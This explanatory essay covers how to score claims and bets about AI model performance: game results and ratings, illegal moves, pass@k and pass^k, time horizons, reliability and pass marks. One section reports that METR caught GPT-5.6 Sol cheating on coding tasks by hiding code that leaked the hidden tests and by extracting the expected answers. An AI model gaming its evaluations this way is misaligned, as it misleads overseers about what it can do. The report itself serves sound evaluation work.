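Anyone settling a claim also has to decide which outcomes of a single trial count as successes. For a multiplication this is easy, because the product is either right or wrong. A game can end in a win, a draw or a loss, and how good each result is depends on the game and the opponent. Some trials stop before producing a result, and sometimes a model gets the right result by breaking the rules.

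### The best result a game allows

The value of a game is the result that follows when both sides play as well as possible. The standard method for computing it, minimax, starts from finished games and works backwards. A finished game of tic-tac-toe is worth +1 if X has won, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if O has won. When X is to move, a position is worth as much as the best position X can reach in one move. When O is to move, it is worth as much as the lowest-valued position O can reach. In symbols,

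v(s) = max v(s′) if X is to move, and v(s) = min v(s′) if O is to move,

where s′ runs over all the positions one move after s. The empty tic-tac-toe board has the value 0, a draw. A program that always picks a move with the best value for its side is a minimax player, and it never does worse than the value of the position it starts from.

No model can beat a minimax player at tic-tac-toe, so the most a trial can require is that the model doesn't lose. A win-or-draw threshold counts every result except a loss as a success. This threshold is hard to meet against a minimax player, because the model loses if even one of its moves turns a drawn position into a lost one.

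The same threshold would be wrong for other games. With best play, the first player wins Connect Four, so a model that moves first and only draws has made a mistake. In Nim, players take stones from piles, and the starting piles determine who can force a win. Rada and Lisý started every game from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which the second player can always win. Their models moved first in half of the games, so the best possible score against a perfect opponent was 50 wins in 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved that score, although someone who didn't know which player could force a win might mistake it for chance. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, won 44, so it lost six games it could have won.

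Nobody knows whether perfect play in chess leads to a win or a draw, because the game has too many positions to compute. A draw is an excellent result against a world champion but a poor one against a beginner. Draws can also be common. In *ChessArena* (2025), a competition between language models, just under 44% of the games had no winner. If those games count as successes for both players, the average player succeeds in about 72% of its games. If only wins count, the figure is about 28%.

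### A losing move in a game that counts as a success

Suppose a model plays O in tic-tac-toe against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left.

1. X takes 1, a corner.
2. O takes 9, the opposite corner. Only the centre would have held the draw, so this move loses against good play.
3. X takes 2 and misses the win. After X at 3, O would have had to block at 2. X would then have taken 7, with threats to win at both 4 and 5, and O could have blocked only one of them.
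4. O takes 3, which blocks the top row and threatens to complete the right-hand column.
5. X takes 8 and leaves the column open.
6. O takes 6 and wins.

A rule based on results counts this game as a success, even if it requires a win. A rule based on moves marks O's first move as an error. A minimax player would have won every time after that move, but the random opponent had only about a 2% chance of exploiting it, assuming O made no further mistake. X would have had to choose 3 or 7 from the seven empty squares, then the one square in five that makes a double threat, then the winning square from the last three (2/7 × 1/5 × 1/3).

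Results can also hide bad moves in games between models. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a game of tic-tac-toe that GPT-4o won after Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash overlooked an immediate win. GPT-4o had also made a move that neither secured a win nor properly blocked its opponent.

A tester who scores by move checks whether each move was among the best available. Rada and Lisý's move scores, which cover only positions where a wrong move is available, are closely linked to the results against a minimax player. The model's first mistake loses the game, and later moves aren't scored because they are all equally bad, so each lost game contains one scored mistake. GPT-5 mini lost 16 games in 100 and made a mistake in 7.8% of its scored moves, which implies about 205 scored moves, or two per game. With two scored moves per game, a model that gets 95% of them right still loses about one game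 in ten.

In most chess positions nobody knows the best move for certain, so testers rely on a chess engine, a program that plays far better than people do. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the engine Stockfish to estimate the models' chances of winning as their games went on. Those chances were roughly equal in the opening and diverged in the middle of the game. Engine scores show where a model goes wrong, but they depend on which engine the tester uses and how long it searches. For a bet, the result is usually the better measure because anyone can see who won, but testing a claim that the model understands the game also requires examining its moves.

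### Perfect, random and human opponents

In *Testing spatial reasoning of Large Language Models*, Liga and Pasetto (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 each play four games of tic-tac-toe on the ordinary board against a minimax program, which always moved first. The models lost 11 of the 12 games, and Claude 2 drew the other. Liga and Pasetto also tried four other models but dropped them because they couldn't follow the instructions well enough.

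The four games differed in the wording that accompanied each of the program's moves. One version was neutral, and the others added an instruction to win, a threat to erase the model if it didn't, or an insult. A win was impossible, so these prompts called for a better result than the model could achieve. If a draw counts as a success, it makes sense to tell the model so, because a model that believes it must win may take unnecessary risks. Game Arena's poker prompt states the goal for a similar reason, since a model might otherwise reasonably protect its chips instead of maximising its expected winnings.

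Models from 2025 and 2026 do much better, by an amount that depends on the opponent. Rada and Lisý had each model play 100 games against a random player and 100 against one that uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), in addition to the games against a minimax player. An MCTS player chooses its moves by trying many random continuations, so it is strong but makes occasional mistakes. The table gives the number of games each model won or drew.

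| Model | Random | MCTS | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 97 | 75 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92 | 68 | 80 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99 | 93 | 84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 98 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 97 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With a pass mark of 90, every model in the table passes against the random player, but three fail against minimax. The scores against the random player look less impressive given that another random player, moving first half the time, would win or draw about 56% of its games. When both sides move at random, the first player wins about 58% of games, the second wins 29% and the rest are draws.

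GPT-OSS did worse against MCTS than against the stronger minimax player, mainly because it failed to return a legal move in 23 games against MCTS, compared with 8 against minimax. It drew 88% of the games it finished against MCTS and 87% of those against minimax. Rada and Lisý suggest that MCTS's mistakes lead to unusual positions that were rare in the model's training data. A perfect opponent wins after any losing move but doesn't lead the model into every kind of position, so showing that the model never loses to anybody would require checking all the positions it can reach.

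In Connect Four, the choice of opponent can reverse the verdict. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all 10 games against the random player and none of the 10 against MCTS. Against MCTS they lasted only about 10 moves of their own, although each model moved first in half of the games and the first player can force a win.

A language model can lose to a player that picks legal moves at random. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested small language models on a newly invented strategy game. When the software allowed only legal moves, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won 5 games against the random player, drew 8 and lost 37. A smaller model from the Ministral family won 1, drew 2 and lost 47.

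A good record against one opponent may not carry over to others. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a small model given extra training on tic-tac-toe drew all 16 of its games against one large commercial model. But only 77% of its moves were optimal in the games it completed, and it lost 84 of its 154 games overall, all to stronger models. The 16 draws may also be weaker evidence than 16 varied games would be. Liga and Pasetto noticed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to repeat their moves in a given position, and two players who both do this will keep replaying one game. Rada and Lisý's minimax player avoids this by choosing at random among equally good moves.

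The phrase "a human opponent" doesn't specify a level of skill. *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, by Taylor Gordon Lunt, describes a 90-game tournament between four OpenAI models, a random player and a team of five friends and relatives, which counted as one player. They played six board games, three of them new, and each pair of players met once at each. Lunt estimated that all five people were rated below 1000 at chess, which is beginner level, and most had never played chess before. But the team won all five of its chess games, including the one against GPT-5. Across all six board games, GPT-5 scored 27 points and the humans scored 23.5.

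A win may also not count if the opponent wasn't playing seriously. Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* requires only one win by the end of 2028 against someone rated above 2700, but the creator will ignore games played for fun, such as one that a grandmaster loses after playing the Bongcloud, a joke opening. Manifold's *By when will LLM chess bots beat other engines?* is much stricter, and a single win would count for almost nothing. An engine based on a language model has to be rated above the latest Stockfish with 99.9% confidence, and at least three people have to reproduce the result.

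### Chess ratings

A rating summarises results against many opponents. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw 0.5. Game Arena uses a scale of this kind for chess. Every pair of models played 40 games, 20 with each colour, so that the advantage of moving first cancelled out. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came top with 1325, GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The gap of 392 points between Gemini and GPT-5.2 corresponds to an expected score of about 0.9 points per game, or 36 out of 40.

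These ratings only compare the models with one another, because Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the weakest model's rating to 0, so a Gemini model rated 1325 on this list doesn't necessarily play like a person rated 1325. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings on the scale that the chess site Lichess uses for fast games. It puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster. The paper's own much smaller system reached 2697, but it contains a network built for and trained on chess, so a bet on general-purpose models would probably exclude it. A bet that a model "plays at 2000 level" should name the rating scale and the type of game, because neither of these lists uses the ratings of FIDE, the international chess federation.

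### One game against a player rated 1900

Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?* has unusually complete rules for single games. The creator, who has a FIDE rating of about 1900, plays one rapid game against each new model and always takes White. Before every move, the model receives the moves so far and the current position in standard notation. It has no time limit and may resign or offer a draw. It loses if it uses an outside tool or attempts three illegal moves. Harmless variations in notation, such as naming the knight's starting file unnecessarily, do not count as illegal moves.

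By April 2026 the creator had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Meta's Muse Spark. GPT-5.4 misplayed the opening and was later checkmated. Muse Spark was the first model to lose under the rule on illegal moves. It kept attempting an illegal recapture even after the creator had told it the move was illegal.

The game against Opus 4.7 ended by adjudication. If the creator thinks the model is hopelessly lost, roughly equivalent to being a rook down without compensation, a friend looks at the position, and the creator wins if the friend agrees. Opus 4.7 had lost a bishop for nothing and a rook for a knight, which adds up to exactly a rook on the usual scale of piece values. Adjudication saves time when a game is effectively over, but the creator, who had bet against the models, decides when to ask the friend. Publishing all the moves is a good safeguard because anyone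 can check the final position with an engine.

A draw pays 50% on an option for a single model, such as "GPT-6", but nothing on an option such as "Any model announced before 2027", which resolves YES only if some model wins. The price of a single-model option should therefore be close to the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. If traders give a model a 10% chance of winning and a 20% chance of drawing, the fair price is 20%, twice its chance of winning. In April 2026, "Gemini 4" stood at 27% and "Any model announced before 2027" at 21%. These prices could be consistent even if traders were sure that Gemini 4 would appear in 2026, because only the first includes the value of a draw.

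The market's format also limits what its results show. The models always play Black, and in the posted games the creator always opened by advancing the queen's pawn and then the pawn beside it, so the models faced a narrow range of openings. To avoid this problem, one version of Game Arena's chess test starts from 20 popular openings.

### Illegal moves and unfinished trials

Models often attempt illegal moves, particularly in complicated games. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) compared tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess, and found that models attempted more illegal moves as the number of options grew and the rules became more intricate. The tests use very different penalties:

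| Test | Consequence of an illegal or unreadable move |
|---|---|
| *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* | Immediate loss |
| Rada and Lisý | The game ends as a failure, listed separately from losses |
| The chess market on Manifold | Loss at the third illegal move of the game |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, chess | Three retries, then loss |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, poker | One retry, then the model checks or folds |
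| *SPIN-Bench* | Loss after 10 illegal moves in a row |
| *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* | Loss after more than 20 illegal attempts in a row |
| *Legal Is Not Good* | The turn ends |

Suppose each move a model attempts has a 3% chance of being illegal, and the model needs 40 legal moves to finish a chess game. If one illegal move forfeits the game, the model finishes 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%, of its games. If the third illegal move forfeits the game, it finishes about 87%. With three retries on every move, it almost never forfeits. These figures assume that illegal attempts are independent, which isn't always true. Muse Spark, for example, kept trying the same illegal recapture. Retries do little to help a model that has lost track of the board.

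Giving the model a list of legal moves reduces invalid moves but doesn't always eliminate them. In ChessArena, GPT-4.1 and several other models forfeited many games even with such a list, because they failed to return an acceptable move in the required format. The Llama model in *Legal Is Not Good* made an invalid move in 2,966 of 3,026 decisions when it answered in free text. Restricting it to legal moves eliminated those errors, but it still lost most of its games to the random player. Training can also eliminate illegal moves without making a model strong. The small tic-tac-toe model in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* forfeited 121 of 160 games before extra training and none afterwards, when all its losses came through normal play.

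An illegal move is normally a failure to play the game, so it makes sense to count it against the model. How to score an unreadable answer is less clear, because the model may have chosen a good move and written it in the wrong format. Liga and Pasetto reminded a model if it left out its move. That is reasonable if the claim is about skill at the game, but if the claim is that the model can play unattended, the omission should count as a failure.

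The rules should also cover several other events:

- **Running out of tokens, time or money.** For *LLMs and path autonomy*, a blogger set GPT-5.5 against Opus 4.8 with a limit of 128,000 tokens per move and a budget of $15 for each model. Rules for such a match need to state whether a model loses when it reaches the limit, and what happens to an unfinished game when the money runs out.
- **Resignation and draw offers.** A model may resign a position that it could still have drawn. This should count as a loss if the model had permission to resign. A human opponent who has money on the result also needs a rule for when to accept a draw.
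- **Refusal.** A bet that the model will finish the game should count this as a failure.
- **Use of a forbidden tool.** An instruction not to use tools is hard to enforce if the tester can't see whether the model used one. Turning the tools off is safer.
- **Technical faults.** If the connection to the model fails, the tester should repeat the request. In Game Arena's version of the party game Werewolf, the software does this automatically.

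Excluding a trial can change the verdict as much as scoring it differently. Against MCTS, GPT-OSS falls short of an 80% pass mark if its 23 missing moves count and meets it if they are excluded, so the tester should decide before the first game whether missing moves count.

### When the model gets the answer by cheating

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Sol often cheated, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted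 hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same data:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR's standard method counts cheating as a failure, which suits a claim that the model can do the work as instructed. This may underestimate the model's skill, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as a success overstates that skill, because reading the expected answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. It suits a claim about a different ability, passing the tests by any means, which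 could matter to someone assessing the model's danger.

Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. Harding and Sharadin's analysis might still support discarding them if a cheating run isn't a real attempt at the task. All three estimates also depend on how well METR detected cheating, because any cheating it missed counted as an ordinary success. METR adds that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

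## How often the model must succeed

In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that wants early warning of AI-run cyberattacks could reasonably say that the model can do this, while a security firm that wants to sell such attacks as a test of its clients' defences, with one attempt per client, could reasonably say it can't. They accept the same results but need different values of θ, the success rate required for the claim to be true.

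Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts. If the pass mark is one success in ten, both versions pass. If it is more than half, only the later one passes, and if it is 80%, both fail. With only ten attempts, each success rate also has a wide margin of error.

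### What an error costs

A short calculation connects the bar to what someone wants to do with the answers. Suppose a person needs h minutes to do a task and c minutes to check an answer. If the person checks everything the model produces and redoes whatever is wrong, each task takes c + (1 − p)h minutes on average. That is less than h if

p > c/h.

For a ten-minute task with a one-minute check, any success rate above 10% saves time.

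If nobody checks, each error costs whatever damage it does before someone notices. Call this cost L, again in minutes of work. The model's errors then cost (1 − p)L per task on average. A person spends h minutes and also makes errors, at some rate e, so the person costs h + eL. Leaving the task to the model is cheaper if

p > 1 − e − h/L.

For the earlier ten-minute task and a person who never errs, the bar is 80% if an unnoticed error wastes 50 minutes and 99% if it wastes 1,000 minutes. As the time wasted by an error grows, h/L shrinks towards zero and the bar approaches 1 − e, the person's own success rate. The formulas leave out the cost of running the model and count all errors as equally bad, so they give only a starting point.

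### One success in several attempts

A single success can be enough when the success itself does the harm. An attacker who fails can often try again, so the relevant figure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same success rate and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 0.3, five attempts give 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful for real attacks, because one failed attempt may alert the people who run the network. AISI's simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that the results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems. A low pass mark is therefore enough for the claim that a model can complete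 this simulation, but a claim about real companies needs a harder test, whatever the pass mark.

The rules also have to say how long an attempt may last. According to The Decoder, a news site, AISI's tests had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance kept improving up to that limit. With a larger budget, the model might have finished more often than 3 times in 10, because it would have had more room to recover from mistakes within a single attempt.

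The other good case for a low pass mark is work that is easy to check. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 hand-written problems. Each problem came with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right results. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% within 100 attempts.

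That improvement depends heavily on having tests to identify the working programs. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt, and 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the tests to pick a working program from 100 attempts. When they instead picked the program whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model, it solved only 44.5%.

A bet about image generators accepted one correct picture in ten, which made sense because a person can spot the right picture at a glance. Such a low pass mark makes less sense where guessing can succeed. Someone who guesses ten times at a four-option question has about a 94% chance of being right at least once.

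A rule that uses pass@k should also specify the sampling temperature. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. Higher temperatures produce more varied programs, which helps when only one of them has to work.

### More often than not, and four times in five

A bar of 50% suits a claim about what will probably happen, because success is the better prediction for a single attempt when the model's success rate is above 50%. Above that level, asking several times and taking the most common answer also becomes useful. If a model gets a particular multiplication right 80% of the time, and its attempts are independent, at least three of five answers will be right about 94% of the time. The success rate has to be above 50% for each multiplication separately. If a model nearly always gives the same wrong answer to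 one multiplication, the most common answer will be wrong too, however high its average success rate.

An 80% pass mark suits someone who wants to hand over a task and only occasionally repair the result. METR calculates time horizons at both 50% and 80%, and the two can differ greatly. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Anyone who quotes only the longer figure is describing tasks that the model fails about half the time.

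Both figures come from one curve that METR fits to the results. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h₅₀)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.58. The same curve would then reach 99% at tasks of about seven seconds. Nobody should take that figure literally, because it relies on the assumed shape of the curve far from its middle, where a few faulty tasks could change it a lot. But it does show that a 50% horizon says little about the work a model can do almost without error.

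Time horizons are also hard to estimate for models that rarely fail. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when estimating their time horizons for cyber tasks, to keep results comparable. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours. A bet that a model's 80% horizon exceeds a week would need tasks long enough for the model to start failing.

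### 99%, and every attempt

A high pass mark suits work where errors do serious harm and nobody catches them in time. A system that handles 1,000 requests a day makes 200 errors a day at an 80% success rate and 10 at 99%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software tools. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews what it does, but unacceptable when its output takes effect immediately.

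To complete a multi-step task at a given rate, a model must complete each step at a higher rate. If the 32 steps of AISI's simulation were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get each step right 96.3% of the time to finish in 30% of its attempts, 98.4% to finish in 60%, and 99.97% to finish in 99%.

For work of this kind, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Their benchmark simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. One language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a water bottle, and the model under test has to follow the company's policy and make the right changes in a database. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. With a constant success rate and independent attempts,

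pass^k = p^k.

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability 0.8, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) is above 99.99%, while its chance of succeeding on all eight (pass^8) is about 17%. The table shows how much the same model's results can differ under different pass marks.

| Success rate p | At least 1 of 8 | At least 3 of 5 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
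| 30% | 94% | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 94% | 17% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

If a test requires a model to be right on all 8 trials, a model that is right 99% of the time will still fail the test about once in 13 attempts. A rule that allows no failures over a longer series is even stricter.

### When some instances are harder than others

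These short formulas assume that every instance is equally hard. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of about 0.36. Putting that average into the formulas gives very different results from working out each problem separately and then averaging:

| | Formula with the average rate | Average over the three problems |
|---|---|---|
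| pass@8 | 97% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 0.03% | 14% |

The short formula overstates pass@8 because extra attempts hardly help with the third problem, and it understates pass^8 because the model will often solve the first problem eight times in a row.

The remedy is to try each instance several times and average afterwards. If a model succeeds in c of n trials on one instance, the estimates for that instance are

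pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 3, it is 56/120, or 47%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, since no group of three can consist only of failures when there are just two failures. Chen and colleagues took 200 samples per problem, which makes such estimates much steadier.

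Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task eight times out of eight, was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

Much newer models show the same pattern. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks in real software products, reports that Kimi-K3 succeeded in 73.8% of its attempts. Its pass@3 was 87.6% and its pass^3 was 58.8%, whereas the short formulas would have given 98% and 40%. Kimi-K3 therefore solved about 59% of the tasks on all three attempts, 12% on none, and the remaining 29% on one or two.

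The rules must therefore specify whether "eight in a row" means the same instance eight times or eight different ones. If a tester draws each instance at random, the chance of eight successes is p⁸, where p is the average success rate, however much the instances vary in difficulty. GPT-4o would correctly handle the requests of eight randomly chosen shop customers in a row about 2% of the time, but it would correctly handle one randomly chosen customer's request eight times in a row nearly 25% of the time.

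### As often as a person

If a claim compares models with people, the natural pass mark is the rate at which people succeed. Traders on the Manifold market *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve* bet on whether, at the end of 2024, people would still know of a task that most humans can solve and no top language model can. The task had to require only pen and paper, and a person had to be able to learn it in under 15 minutes. Models could have the best prompt anyone could find and could write out their working, but could not use code.

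The creator held that a model can do a task if some prompt gets it to solve at least 3 of 5 problems. A trader replied that this is not what being able to solve a problem means. The trader's company had tried to use language models to interpret date ranges and needed a success rate of at least 99%, but the models reached about 80% at most. The trader was confident that average people with clear instructions would reach 99%.

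The company had good reason to need 99%, because software that receives a wrong date range will usually use it anyway. But the market was about whether people do better than models, and the creator wanted the same standard for both. He described a matching test for humans, in which experts would train each person in a random sample for one hour. Each person would then get five problems, with 15 minutes for each, and would win $1,000 for solving at least three. If at least half the people did so, the experts would win $10,000 each and the task would count as one that most humans can solve.

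The creator also answered the complaint about the pass mark, saying that anyone who wants a stricter standard can build it into the task, so that one problem is to "solve ten out of ten easy Sudokus". A model that is right 80% of the time would normally pass on single problems, since it would solve at least 3 of 5 about 94% of the time. But it would get ten in a row right only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and would manage at least 3 of 5 such series about 1% of the time. A person who is right 99% of the time would pass that stricter test more than 99% of the time. If the trader's figures were correct for the market's conditions, "interpret ten date ranges without a mistake" would be the kind of task the market was set up to find.

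There are reasons to doubt that they were. The market allowed the model to write out its reasoning, but the company could not afford this, so 80% may be too low. The 99% for people was a guess. The creator said he didn't expect anyone to run his test on humans, and proposed to rely on examples and on what the community could reasonably believe. Bundling can also make people run out of time. Ten date ranges fit into 15 minutes, but ten Sudokus may not, in which case most people would fail.

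Other traders disagreed about what people can do. One reported that ChatGPT had multiplied 78.1 by 63.2 and got 4929.92 instead of 4935.92, and argued that a human could do the calculation and check it many times. The creator answered that if humans get unlimited time and attempts, models should too. Another participant doubted that most people could do the multiplication. The traders would have learned more by testing even 50 ordinary people, although that would have cost far more than the play money at stake.

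A human success rate depends on training, time and reward, much as a model's depends on its prompt and settings. A bet that uses a human success rate has to specify the conditions under which people are tested. In a successor market that runs to the end of 2026, *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, someone proposed keeping a password secret whatever the prompt. The creator rejected the task, partly because the market was about reasoning and partly because most people would give up the password for $10,000. The proposer thought that people who did so should count as failures.

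### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

Users can live with a model that always fails on the same tasks more easily than with one that fails at random, because they can learn which tasks to keep away from it. Accuracy, the average success rate, can be the same for both, so Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure such differences separately. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and defined twelve measures in four groups:

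- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use similar actions in a similar order, and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** how much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident about the tasks it gets right.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the violations are.

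For a task with observed success rate p̂, the consistency of outcomes is

(2p̂ − 1)².

This score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, a model that always fails the same fifth of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest scores 1, while a model that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36. With only five runs per task, the second model would score about 0.49 on average, because small samples tend to make a model look more consistent than it is.

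The first version of the paper used a formula for this measure that later had to be corrected. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored the same as one that succeeded in three. *New Paper*, a post about the work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%, which date from before the correction. The corrected averages range from 55% to 87%.

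Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research and reasoning tasks for a general assistant, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They excluded another 24 airline tasks because the tasks or their answers contained errors. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the setting was available. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately introduced faults in the tools.

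Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were not clearly better at predicting which tasks they would fail. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

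On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5's results differ considerably between the two benchmarks. The model had an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency score of 0.61 on one, and 79.5% and 0.84 on the other. High consistency alone doesn't show that an agent is good, because an agent that regularly fails is also consistent. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on only 16.7% of its tasks, but its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than GPT-5.5's average of 0.71.

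The reliability gains look small partly because of the scale. Overall reliability scores in the tracker run from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy runs from 17% to 80%. A score that starts at 0.69 has less room to rise, and the best agent is less than half as far from a perfect score as the worst. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference between their scores. The finding that gains are small also rests on two benchmarks, with one set of agent software for each, and *ReliabilityBench* and similar projects may find other patterns under different kinds of stress. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties and the judge.

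One objection to this approach is that models will become reliable anyway as their accuracy improves, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but consider current models far from it. In their post, they estimate that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before its reliability stopped mattering. A straight-line projection of their own scores would reach 100% in about three years. They don't believe this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they say that only time will tell.

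Consistency is also undesirable in some work. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time would score well for consistency but be nearly useless. But when parties bet on whether a model does a task "reliably", consistency may be what they mean. They could then require the model to succeed in all of five runs on at least 45 of 50 instances. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every instance would almost certainly fail, since it would succeed in all five runs on only about 59% of them. A model that always solves the same 45 instances and never the other five would pass, although its average is also 90%.

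## How many trials to run and how to read the result

The number of successes in a test varies by chance. A model with a true success rate of 80% will occasionally get 46 of 50 trials right, and one with a true rate of 95% will occasionally get only 43. No pass mark can prevent this, but whoever sets one can calculate beforehand how often it will lead to the wrong verdict.

### The binomial model

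Suppose that a tester runs n trials, that each succeeds with the same probability p, and that no trial affects another. The chance of exactly k successes is then

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k trials from n. The chance of passing is the sum of this formula over every k from the pass mark up to n. With a pass mark of 3 in 5 and a model that succeeds half of the time, the terms for 3, 4 and 5 successes are 10/32, 5/32 and 1/32, so the model passes 50% of the time.

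Statisticians call this the binomial model. It assumes a fixed number of independent trials, each with two possible outcomes and the same success rate. The rate counts as the same even if some instances are harder than others, as long as the tester draws every instance at random from the same source.

Trials are not independent if the tester uses the same instance several times, or runs them all in one conversation, where earlier answers become part of the input for later ones. In a game, they are also not independent if the opponent and the model both always reply in the same way.

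### Choosing the pass mark

Companies that buy parts in bulk have a similar problem, since they can't inspect every part. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the usual solution, which is to inspect n parts and accept the batch if at most c are defective. A pass mark of 45 in 50 is a plan of this kind, with n = 50 and c = 5.

To find n and c, the parties to a bet choose a success rate that clearly deserves to pass, say 95%, and one that clearly deserves to fail, say 80%. They also choose how often they will tolerate a wrong verdict in each case, say 5% of the time. Then, for each possible number of permitted failures, c, they find the smallest number of trials, n, with which an 80% model passes at most 5% of the time, and check how often a 95% model would pass the same test.

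| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 95% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 49% |
| 1 | 22 | 70% |
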